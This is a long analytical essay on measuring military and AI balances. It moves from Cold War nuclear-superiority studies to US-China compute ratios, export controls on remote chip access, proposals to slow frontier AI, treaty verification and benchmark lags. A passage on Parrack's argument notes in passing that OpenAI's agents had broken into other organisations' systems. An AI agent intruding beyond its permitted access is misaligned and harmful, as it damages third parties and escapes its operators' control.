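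Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev re-ran Kroenig's analysis in a 2013 draft paper, *Survivability not Superiority*. The two entries for each pair are not independent, so the statistical software has to treat them as a group. An error in Kroenig's file had produced 17 groups instead of 26. His original p-value, the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if superiority made no difference, was 0.003. It rose to 0.039 once they fixed the groups, and to 0.072 with a better correction for small samples, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. With the groups fixed, removing Britain and France also made the result insignificant, contrary to what Kroenig had reported.

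They then questioned several of his entries, noting, for example, that France had no usable weapons in 1961. They proposed seven revisions and simulated what would happen if each had only some chance of being right. The p-value was already close enough to 0.10 that a 5 percent chance pushed it above.

A more serious problem is that the state with more warheads also had stronger conventional forces in all but two of the 26 pairs, so it is hard to tell from Kroenig's data whether states won because of their warheads or because they were powerful in general. Higgins and colleagues found that winning was more consistently associated with having a secure second strike than with having more warheads. That fits the case against superiority, though they warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few crises.

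### Threats

*Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's (2017) book on nuclear coercion, examined 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded some change and threatened force if it did not get it. It counted a threat as successful if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time, and other challengers 32 percent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16 percent.

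They measured nuclear strength in five ways:

- whether the challenger had any nuclear weapons
- how many it had
- whether it had more than the target
- the ratio of the two arsenals
- the difference between them

None of the five measures helped to predict whether a threat succeeded, after controlling for other factors such as conventional power and what was at stake. Nuclear states had not simply picked harder disputes. If anything they had picked easier ones, since 51 percent of their demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent for other states. American threats failed even when the target had little to lose by giving in, as when North Korea held the crew of the USS Pueblo in 1968.

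Kroenig thought the dataset must be faulty, because in some versions of the analysis weaker states were more successful at making threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that scholars should judge data by how it was collected, not by whether they like the results. The principle is fair, but such an odd result still needs an explanation.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, suggest that a nuclear lead could bring benefits that a dataset of threats would not show. On their account, a government that fears a stronger opponent will often give way before it is threatened. The ones that hold out care a great deal about the dispute or think they can resist, so the threats in a dataset are mostly between well-matched sides, and the nuclear balance can't predict who wins. However, Sechser and Fuhrmann tried a statistical model that allowed for states choosing when to make threats,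 and their result barely changed.

The study also has little evidence about the superpowers. Only four of the failed threats that Sechser and Fuhrmann list had a nuclear-armed target, and none of those was between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union made three against China, and India made one against Pakistan. The study has good evidence on whether a nuclear state can coerce a non-nuclear one, but that is mostly a different question from whether 10,000 warheads are better than 3,500.

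Most of these threats did not involve nuclear weapons. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), Downes and Glaser looked for cases in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or tacitly, to use a nuclear weapon. They found ten since 1945 and judged three plausible successes: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. They think a large advantage can help when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did for Japan, but they reject the idea that having more weapons matters when both sides have large forces that can survive an attack.

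There are so few cases that the results depend on how each scholar reads the history. Scholars disagree, for example, about the 1969 clash between the Soviet Union and China, when the Soviet lead was enormous. Kroenig counted it as a Soviet victory. The dataset he was using recorded a stalemate, and Higgins and colleagues agreed with the dataset because Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island. Sechser and Fuhrmann recorded two failed threats, but under a looser definition they counted one as a success because China agreed to negotiate. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, notes that a border agreement took another 22 years.

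### Was anyone counting warheads?

All of these statistical tests measure strength by the number of warheads a state has, or only by whether it has any. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, objects that governments look at many other features of a force and often have poor information about the other side's. He repeated two prominent recent studies with other measures of the balance and found that the results depended on the measure. He concludes from archives and interviews on both sides of the Cold War that leaders judged the balance inconsistently and subjectively.

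The Angola war of 1975 shows how much the result can depend on the choice of measure. Higgins and colleagues could make Kroenig's result significant at the usual level only by leaving that crisis out, so it presumably counts against the claim that superiority helps. The United States had more than three times as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union at the time, but fewer launchers. If Kroenig had counted launchers, the Soviet Union would have been the superior side and the crisis would have supported him. The superior side in the Middle East war of 1973 would also have changed, by a very small margin. With 26 pairs, a few such changes can decide the result.

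A warhead count is also a poor test of Kroenig's theory. He argues that superiority helps because it reduces the damage a country would suffer, mainly by letting it destroy enemy weapons before they are launched. The Poseidon warheads behind most of the American lead in the mid-1970s could not destroy missiles in silos, so they raised the count without reducing the damage to the United States. A measure of each side's ability to destroy silos, or of the weapons that would survive a first strike, would test the theory better.

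In some crises the leaders can't have known the count. Kroenig treated India as the superior nuclear power in its 1999 Kargil conflict with Pakistan. According to the Stimson Center, he relied heavily on an estimate of how much weapons material each country had, which doesn't show how many warheads it had finished. American intelligence later concluded that Pakistan had turned most of its material into weapons and India had not. If scholars still can't say who was ahead, the balance seems unlikely to have decided how either government behaved.

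### The view from allied capitals

The argument from perceptions is harder to test, but American intelligence made one attempt at the height of the debate over throw-weight. The CIA's *Perceptions of the US-Soviet Strategic Balance* (1975) surveyed newspapers and broadcasts in West Germany, Britain, France and Japan from September 1974 to February 1975, the months around the Vladivostok summit.

German commentators worried about a Soviet advantage, most persistently in throw-weight. *Der Spiegel* thought the agreement might allow a surprise attack on American ICBMs. The British press was more concerned about large MIRVed missiles and how to verify a limit on them. *The Economist* calculated that even with equal numbers of MIRVed missiles, the Soviets might deliver three or four times the American megatonnage. In France, Michel Tatu of *Le Monde* thought the Soviets had made an important concession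 by accepting equal ceilings. Japanese commentators worried about the high ceilings, but also saw the superpowers becoming more dependent on each other and agreeing that better relations required a nuclear balance. Only one Japanese writer clearly thought the Soviets had got much the better of the deal.

So people abroad did notice the balance, but they disagreed about who was ahead. Much of what they wrote came from Washington. *Die Welt* repeated a forecast, based on American calculations, that the Soviets could have 15,000 to 17,000 MIRV warheads by 1980 against about 10,000 American ones. In 1980 the United States was still ahead by about 3,100 strategic warheads. Other writers cited Schlesinger, Senator Jackson or unnamed "critical observers in Washington". American officials warned that allies would see weakness, but what was written abroad partly repeated those officials' own warnings.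 Some details were also wrong. *The Guardian* credited the SS-9 with six warheads, twice as many as any deployed version carried.

There was little sign that these impressions changed what governments did. German ministers asked for strong conventional forces and warned against defence cuts, but they had their own reasons to do so, and none of them assessed the nuclear agreement in detail. The CIA also found nothing in diplomatic cables that changed the picture. Six months of newspapers can't rule out a slower loss of confidence, and they aren't evidence of how Soviet leaders saw the balance. According to the covering letter, there was no agreed method for studying perceptions. Still, this evidence was too weak to justify spending money on throw-weight for the sake of allied opinion.

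### Why the measures do not add up to one ranking

Raymond Aron, the best known of the French commentators, wrote that Kissinger had hoped to agree with the Soviets on a system for calculating equivalence, and that the Vladivostok agreement had "abandoned equivalence and gone back to equality." Such a system would have had to combine several measures into one score.

With each side ahead on some measures, the score depends on the weights. Take just two measures from the mid-1970s. The United States had 3.07 times as many warheads, and the Soviet Union had up to 2.2 times as much missile throw-weight. Here are four ways to combine them:

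| Method | Result | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Average the American share of each total, with equal weights | 53 percent | United States |
| The same, with 60 percent of the weight on throw-weight | 49 percent | Soviet Union |
| Average the ratios of American to Soviet strength | 1.76 | United States |
| Average the ratios of Soviet to American strength | 1.26 | Soviet Union |

The first two rows differ only in the weights. The last two differ even though both use the same figures and weight the measures equally. Averaging ratios favours whichever country is on top of the fraction, because a large lead can add a lot to the average, while a large deficit can only pull a ratio down towards zero. Someone who weights the measures equally has therefore still made a choice, perhaps without noticing.

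A formula can avoid arbitrary weights if it describes a specific task. The K factor does, since physics largely settles how much accuracy makes up for a smaller warhead in an attack on a silo. But it works only for that task. Kennedy and Kuhlman (1978), in *The Quantitative Balance*, a study for the US Army War College, criticised the political scientist R. J. Rummel for adding up K factors across the whole Soviet force. By one calculation, an attacker needed a total of 82,080 to destroy 97 percent of American silos. Rummel projected that the Soviets might have about 80,000 in 1980 and 800,000 in 1985. Kennedy and Kuhlman pointed out that a single 25-megaton warhead with a CEP of 0.01 nautical miles would score:

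25^(2/3) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 85,500

By Rummel's method, one missile could destroy more than a thousand silos.

No single task, such as destroying a silo, can serve as a test of the balance as a whole. Planners who wanted to threaten cities, destroy missiles or impress allies would each value throw-weight differently, and more information about the weapons would not make them agree. Kennedy and Kuhlman thought the uncertainties were wide enough that either country could change its forces a good deal without upsetting their rough equality.

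## Compute as a measure of the AI balance

Compute is the processing capacity available to train and run AI models. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Running the trained model, called inference, takes far less computation per answer than training does, but a popular model produces a very large number of answers. Both require thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones.

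Analysts count compute for some of the same reasons they once counted launchers. Chips are physical and expensive, and only a few companies can make good ones. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion, or roughly 2 percent of American GDP, on building clusters of AI chips this year.

### Turning different chips into one unit

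Data centres hold many kinds of chip, so analysts usually convert them all into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. They divide each chip's processing speed by the H100's, multiply by the number of chips of that kind, and add up the results. Equivalent megatonnage put warheads of different yields on one scale in much the same way.

The result depends on which property of the chip goes into the division. Here are three Nvidia chips, scored first by processing speed (in trillions of 16-bit operations per second) and then by how fast they can read their own memory (in terabytes per second):

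| | Processing speed | H100-equivalents by processing | Memory speed | H100-equivalents by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1 | 3.35 | 1 |
| H200 | 989 | 1 | 4.8 | 1.43 |
| H20 | 148 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 1.19 |

The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, explains that the H100 and H200 contain the same processor. The H200 runs models better because it has more memory, and that memory is more advanced. The H20 is a version that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. Its processing is about a seventh as fast as the H100's, but its memory is faster.

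Training and inference strain different parts of the chip. Training does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches, so processing speed tends to set the limit. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new word or part of a word, so memory speed often sets the limit. Suppose one country has 100,000 H100s and another has 100,000 H20s. The first has 6.7 times as much processing speed but slightly less memory speed. The usual conversion would count only the difference in processing speed.

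Adding up chips also hides how well they work together. To train a large model, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly over fast links, so 100,000 chips in one cluster can do things that the same chips scattered over 100 sites can't. Software affects how much of a chip's rated speed programmers can use, and a chip that often breaks down may hold up all the others in a training run. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, therefore looked at data transfer as well as computing power. They found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on a range of measures, but did not expect China to overtake. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had said that China was "very, very close", but Nvidia stood to gain from looser export rules.

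### The current estimates

Two recent US–China ratios for the countries as a whole are fairly close. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, uses about 9 to 1. The writer Dan Wang uses roughly 7 to 1, without defining it, in *America and China*, an essay for the Hoover Institution's online magazine, Freedom Frequency. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* instead give each country's share of compute. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts the chips themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares a year's production by Nvidia with a year's by Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips.

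| Source | What it compares | US to China |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of chips, 14.3 million and 4.6 million | 3.1 to 1 |
| Parrack | One leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart | 3.5 to 1 |
| AI Futures Project | Shares of compute, about 75 and 15 percent | 5 to 1 |
| RAND | Shares of compute, 77 and 12 percent | 6.4 to 1 |
| Freedom Frequency | National compute | 7 to 1 |
| Parrack | National compute | 9 to 1 |
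| Council on Foreign Relations | Output of Nvidia and Huawei in 2026 | 25 to 1 |

The lowest and highest figures do not measure national compute. Counting chips gives a slow chip the same weight as a fast one, just as counting launchers gave an SS-9 the same weight as a Minuteman, and American companies have more of the fast chips. The production figure covers one year's additions and leaves out the Nvidia chips Chinese firms already own or rent. It is more useful as a forecast. The Council on Foreign Relations generously assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and four million in 2027. Even so, the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because Nvidia's output would grow faster.

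Dates account for some of the remaining differences, since RAND's figure is from May 2025 and Wang thinks the gap is still widening. But the ratio is also very sensitive to the Chinese total, which is smaller and harder to estimate. If the United States has 900 units, a ratio of 9 to 1 means that China has 100, and 7 to 1 means that it has about 129. An error of 29 units in the Chinese total could therefore explain the difference, while the same error in the American total would barely change the ratio.

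An estimate of China's compute based on official sales will miss smuggled chips, and the number missed could be large. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. That is enough power for about a million H100s, each of which needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and the cooling.

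### Where the chips stand, who owns them and who uses them

Analysts comparing American and Chinese compute have to decide whether to assign a chip to the country where it is located, the home country of the company that owns it, or the country of the customer who uses it. These can be three different countries, because customers can use chips over the internet. A missile silo in North Dakota raised no such question, since it was on American soil and the United States owned it and controlled its missile.

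Suppose American companies own 800 units of compute and Chinese companies own 100. By owner, the ratio is 8 to 1. Now suppose that the American companies rent 20 of their units to Chinese firms. By user, the ratio is 780 to 120, or 6.5 to 1, although nobody has bought or moved a chip. Location gives a different answer again. If 100 of the American-owned units stand in other countries, including the 20 that Chinese firms rent, and all the Chinese-owned units are in China, there are 700 units on American soil and 100 on Chinese soil:

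| How the units are counted | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By owner | 800 | 100 | 8 to 1 |
| By location | 700 | 100 | 7 to 1 |
| By user | 780 | 120 | 6.5 to 1 |
| On American soil, against all that Chinese firms can use | 700 | 120 | 5.8 to 1 |

The last row mixes two rules, and real estimates do this too. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, so a unit in Texas that a Chinese firm rents counts on both sides. This is reasonable for measuring how much Chinese firms can do, but it makes the result hard to compare with a ratio based on who owns the compute.

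Location is the easiest of the three to observe. The Carnegie Endowment reports by location, and it puts almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States in May 2025. Ownership is a better guide to who could cut off access in a dispute. The count by user is the best measure of what Chinese developers can train, but it is also the hardest to make, because rental contracts are private and customers can use intermediaries.

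Counting compute by user may still not show whose AI benefits. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American cloud services also help Chinese models spread. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so an American company can download one and run it on its own chips for American customers. The owner, user and building are then all American, but the model is Chinese. If 40 of the 780 American-used units in the example ran Chinese models, and Chinese firms ran only Chinese models, the American-to-Chinese ratio by model would be 740 to 160, or 4.6 to 1.

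### The rule on remote access

The American government had long restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore suspected of selling Chinese firms such access. The American government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist on 23 November 2026.

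A few days earlier, on 19 November, a new rule had taken effect. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), described its purpose as preventing companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments by using data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains how it works. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. A company is Chinese for this purpose if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China. (The rule treats Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo the same way.)

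"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than the million or so that smugglers may have brought into China. Sites count together if their owner has linked them to work as a unit. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the US government sees a risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt from this requirement.

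The government has therefore chosen to count by user. But the threshold applies to each data centre or linked group, so Chinese customers could apparently rent just under 760 H100s' worth of compute at each of many separate sites. This would be more useful for running models than for training a large one, which needs fast links between the chips. The headquarters test also leaves out a company that has really moved its parent abroad and the American firm running a downloaded Chinese model for its own customers.

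How well officials enforce the rule could matter more than any difference between existing estimates. Rhodium Group calculates that strict enforcement against remote access and smuggling, together with an end to licensed sales of the H200, would double its 2027 ratio of American to Chinese compute from 6 to 12. If the American total stays the same, this would imply that about half the compute Chinese firms could otherwise use that year would come through those three channels.

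The forecast ratio for 2030 under strict enforcement is 17 if China struggles to make its own chips and 5 if it succeeds. If President Trump lets Chinese firms rent compute from large American cloud companies, the ratio is 5 if China struggles and 3 if it succeeds. Chinese chip production therefore matters about as much as American policy in this forecast, but the range of 3 to 17 is too wide to predict the size of the lead with much precision.

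### Can the United States afford to slow down?

In the autumn of 2026 several heads of AI companies called for "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately developing the most advanced AI more slowly than they could. The obvious objection was that China would catch up, since its best models are only months behind. Parrack replies that the US should protect its lead in compute, which is worth several years, rather than its lead of a few months in models, and that a country can slow its research without giving up any chips.

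In 2025, RAND had made a similar point about total compute. Export controls can't easily stop any one training run, because a determined company can gather enough chips for it. They do more to limit a whole industry, which has to run many models for many customers at once. This would explain how China could have models nearly as good as American ones with so much less compute.

A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, but its research is not 3.5 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that it would be about 1.9 times as fast if both labs had equally capable models. This is close to the square root of 3.5, so the estimate discounts large amounts of compute much as the CIA's rule discounted large warheads. The American lab could match the Chinese lab's compute with 29 percent of its own. With 57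 percent, it would have twice the Chinese lab's research compute and could still extend its lead while using the rest for safety and security.

The other half of the argument is about deployment, meaning the AI systems that a country has at work in its economy and armed forces. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. Parrack thinks the advantage could be greater than that. Take 900 American units and 100 Chinese ones, and suppose China puts half of its compute into research:

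- China has 50 units left for deployment.
- The United States spends 50 on research to match it and has 850 left.
- 850 ÷ 50 = 17, so the United States could deploy 17 times as much.

Parrack also doubts that sprinting is faster. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. A steadier pace would also give American labs time to protect their models from theft. Parrack admits that the lead is close to an illusion until those models are protected, since a rival who copies a model gets the benefit of the research without doing it.

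Parrack says the argument could fail if China pools its compute while the United States cannot, if export controls fail, or if the United States slows down too much and accidentally loses its lead.

Pooling compute seems the most serious issue for research. AI Futures Project sees it as a way for China to catch up, because American compute is divided among rival companies. By Parrack's ratios, if the leading Chinese lab has 20 of China's 100 units of compute, its American counterpart has 3.5 times as much, or 70 of the United States' 900. If China put 50 units into one national project, the American lab would need 71 percent of its compute to match it, and it could not match a project that used all 100. The United States would then have to combine several labs' compute, which would require competitors to share their secrets.

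The deployment argument holds up better. If four American labs each spent 50 units on research without sharing anything, the United States would still have 700 units left against China's 50, or 14 to 1. The argument would also hold if export controls partly failed. At Rhodium's lowest ratio for 2030, the United States would have 300 units, and subtracting a single 50-unit research budget would leave 250 against China's 50, or 5 to 1. That is much smaller than 17 to 1, though, and might not be enough if Chinese companies made better use of their chips.

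The United States could lose its lead by accident, partly because China's compute is hard to measure. Parrack suggests that the United States could use, say, twice as much compute for research as China. If American officials thought China was using 50 units when it was using 80, they would aim for 100 and have a lead of only 1.25 to 1. An error of this size is easy to imagine because so many chips are smuggled or rented.

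tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, suggest asking what the gap would look like if the United States did slow down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that China develops itself and those it gets from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If most of the Chinese progress comes from distillation, a slower American frontier would leave less to copy, and China would slow down too. If most of it is home-grown, China would keep going at its own speed. The ratio of compute can't tell these cases apart.

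### Compute as a unit in a treaty

Others think a slowdown would work only if China joined in. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) calls for reciprocal Chinese restraint, and josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026) argues that a unilateral slowdown would fail. An agreement would have to count something, and compute is an obvious candidate. The American rule on remote access already sets a legal limit in terms of total processing performance.

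Some of what a treaty would need to check is visible from outside. A large data centre takes a long time to build, needs a lot of electricity and gives off heat, so satellites can find it and analysts can estimate how much power it uses. But power is only a rough guide to compute, because newer chips do more computation per watt, so a limit on power would favour the country with more efficient chips.

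Satellite images do not show which chips a data centre contains. Chips are much easier to hide than missiles because they come in boxes and run in any building with enough power and cooling. A limit on the largest data centres would be easier to check than a limit on the national total, but a country might then spread its chips over many small sites.

It is harder still to check what the chips are doing. A treaty meant to slow down research would have to separate research from ordinary service to customers, and the same chip can do one in the morning and the other in the afternoon. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way for AI companies to report this:

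1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what kind of chip and for how many hours.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalent hours.
3. It sorts the jobs into those that help make AI more capable and those that don't, using a mixture of AI and human judgement.
4. It publishes the totals, and an independent auditor checks them.

In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on making AI more capable. They suggest capping that share at 15 percent from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a rapid feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

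Larsen and Dean concede that the line between the two kinds of work is hard to define. A company can answer customers' questions and later train a new model on the answers, so a job that was service when it ran becomes research afterwards. Safety research can also make models more capable. An audit covers only the compute the auditor knows about, so a company could hide some of its chips and obey the cap on the rest. An American auditor can be given full access to an American company's records, but Chinese officials would need similar access to check the United States, and those records would contain the secrets that each country wants to keep from the other.

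The tools for doing this without giving away secrets are still at an early stage, whereas in the first SALT talks both governments could rely on satellites that already worked. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that the government build a fully verifiable data centre, fund research on verification and have the intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute without the other side's help. It also recommends that American officials use their existing dialogue on AI with China to prepare for verification.

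A limit on compute would probably constrain AI less over time, even if everyone obeyed it, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation. A cap on chips would give them more reason to look for these methods, just as limits on launchers led both superpowers to put more warheads on each missile.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and several natural-looking formulas for limiting compute would do that. If the United States had 900 units of compute and China had 100, a 15 percent cap on research would allow them 135 and 15 units, which keeps the ratio at 9 to 1. A cap of 50 units each would make research equal but leave the United States 850 units for deployment and China 50, a ratio of 17 to 1. Equal totals would require the United States to switch off 800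 units, or to wait while China acquired another 800. Salib thinks the United States would have to threaten to throttle China's progress to get an agreement.

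## Model performance as a measure of the AI balance

Model performance measures what a country's companies have built so far, rather than what the country could build or run with its compute. The United States has several times as much compute as China, but on many tests the best Chinese models are only a little behind the best American ones.

People usually state the gap as either a percentage or a lag. Recent reports put the best American score about 3 percent above the best Chinese score. The lag is the time since American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are now, and estimates from 2026 range from about two months to a year.

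### Where the 3 percent comes from

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026 and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford divided the 39-point difference by the lower rating to get 2.7 percent.

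The trouble is that these ratings have no natural zero, so only the differences between them mean anything. On the usual chess scale, a model that leads by d points wins this share of comparisons, leaving out ties:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Take two models rated 1,500 and 1,460, and suppose that Arena decided to add 1,000 points to every rating, or to subtract 1,000:

| Ratings | Difference | Percentage gap | Comparisons the leader wins |
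|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 and 1,460 | 40 | 2.7 percent | 56 percent |
| 2,500 and 2,460 | 40 | 1.6 percent | 56 percent |
| 500 and 460 | 40 | 8.7 percent | 56 percent |

The models are the same in every row, so the percentage gap depends on the arbitrary point where Arena starts its scale. The 56 percent figure is a better summary, since 50 percent would mean that voters had no preference. It shows that the two models were close in March, at least in how much people liked their answers.

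Stanford was also inconsistent about the formula. The best closed model led the best open-weight one by 49 points, which is 3.3 percent of the higher rating and 3.4 percent of the lower. The chapter's summary gives the first figure and its text gives the second. The difference is trivial, but it suggests that little thought went into what the percentage meant.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap had fallen to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, and is based on a different test, LiveBench, which gives models questions and tasks and marks the results. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account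 of the Bloomberg findings.

LiveBench has a real zero, so the percentage is less arbitrary than Arena's. But the gap looks larger if we count the marks each model lost. Anthropic's model lost 16.6 out of 100 and DeepSeek's lost 18.9, which is 14 percent more.

The two figures of about 3 percent come from different tests about half a year apart, so they do not confirm each other. The tests gave very different results in the spring. Stanford found a gap of 2.7 percent in March, while TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gives Bloomberg Intelligence's earlier figures as 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, after a year in which the gap averaged 10 to 15 percent.

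The choice of test matters much more than the choice of formula. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared an earlier DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Here are some of its results, with the gap worked out by Stanford's formula:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96 | 96 | 0 percent |
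| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 99 | 96 | 3 percent |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 90 | 7 percent |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81 | 74 | 9 percent |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 46 | 72 percent |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 44 | 77 percent |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 71 | 32 | 122 percent |

The mathematics tests are a poor measure of the gap between the two models because both score near the maximum. DeepSeek scored 96 percent on SMT 2025, so GPT-5.5 could lead by at most 4 points, however much better it was. DeepSeek still missed four times as many marks, 4 percent against GPT-5.5's 1 percent.

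### How analysts calculate a lag

A lag avoids the problem of the arbitrary scale. The basic method is:

1. Choose a test, or an index that combines several.
2. Find the score of the best Chinese model.
3. Find when an American model first scored that high.
4. Count the months from then until the Chinese model's release.

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier, so it put the lag at about eight months. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would not change this estimate, because the two models would still score about the same.

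CAISI combined its test results using a method from student exams, which estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 12. If DeepSeek has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

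The result still depends on how much weight each field gets. CAISI gave equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Giving more weight to mathematics would probably shorten the estimated lag, while giving more to cyber skills would probably lengthen it.

Other estimates differ in what they compare. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index and has compared Chinese models with American ones since 2023. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, gave a range in a report that 虎嗅网's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) presented to Chinese readers. The New York Times, Dan Wang (whose ratio for national compute was 7 to 1) and Zhang Yaqin (dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University) gave estimates for Chinese models in general. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source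 AI?* used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured open-weight models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results, as read by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 2 months |
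| yaroslavvb | The same model | 2.2 months |
| CAISI | The same model | about 8 months |
| Zhang Yaqin | Leading Chinese models since DeepSeek's breakthrough | 2–3 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
| New York Times | Chinese models, September 2026 | about 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber skills only | 6–7 months |
| Dan Wang | Chinese models, November 2026 | 6–9 months |
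| Center for a New American Security | Chinese models, 2026 | 3–12 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

The first three rows describe the same model in the same month, yet the longest lag is four times the shortest. The disagreement therefore comes mainly from differences between the tests, not from how fast China has been catching up.

"Open-weight" and "Chinese" are also different categories. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo is American, and Raschka found that it was 177 days behind, much further than Kimi. A Chinese company may have a better model that it keeps closed, so when the best open-weight model is Chinese, the Chinese lag on that test can be no longer than the open-weight lag.

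### The same lag with a bigger gap

A lag in months says nothing about how much models improve in a month. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. A lag of seven months is then worth:

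- 7/12 × 6 = 3.5 points at the slower rate
- 7/12 × 14 = 8.2 points at the faster rate

China could stay exactly seven months behind throughout and still see the gap in ability more than double.

The lag in months can also shrink without the gap in ability shrinking. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, but that this lag amounts to 8 points on its index, about as many as a seven-month lag used to represent. The comparison is rough, because the seven-month figure is for Chinese models rather than open-weight ones. Still, a fall in the lag from seven months to four would suggest more catching up than the index shows.

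Index points are themselves hard to interpret, so it helps to look at a more concrete scale. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. Using METR's data, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind and that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The closed models should then be ahead by a factor of:

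2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

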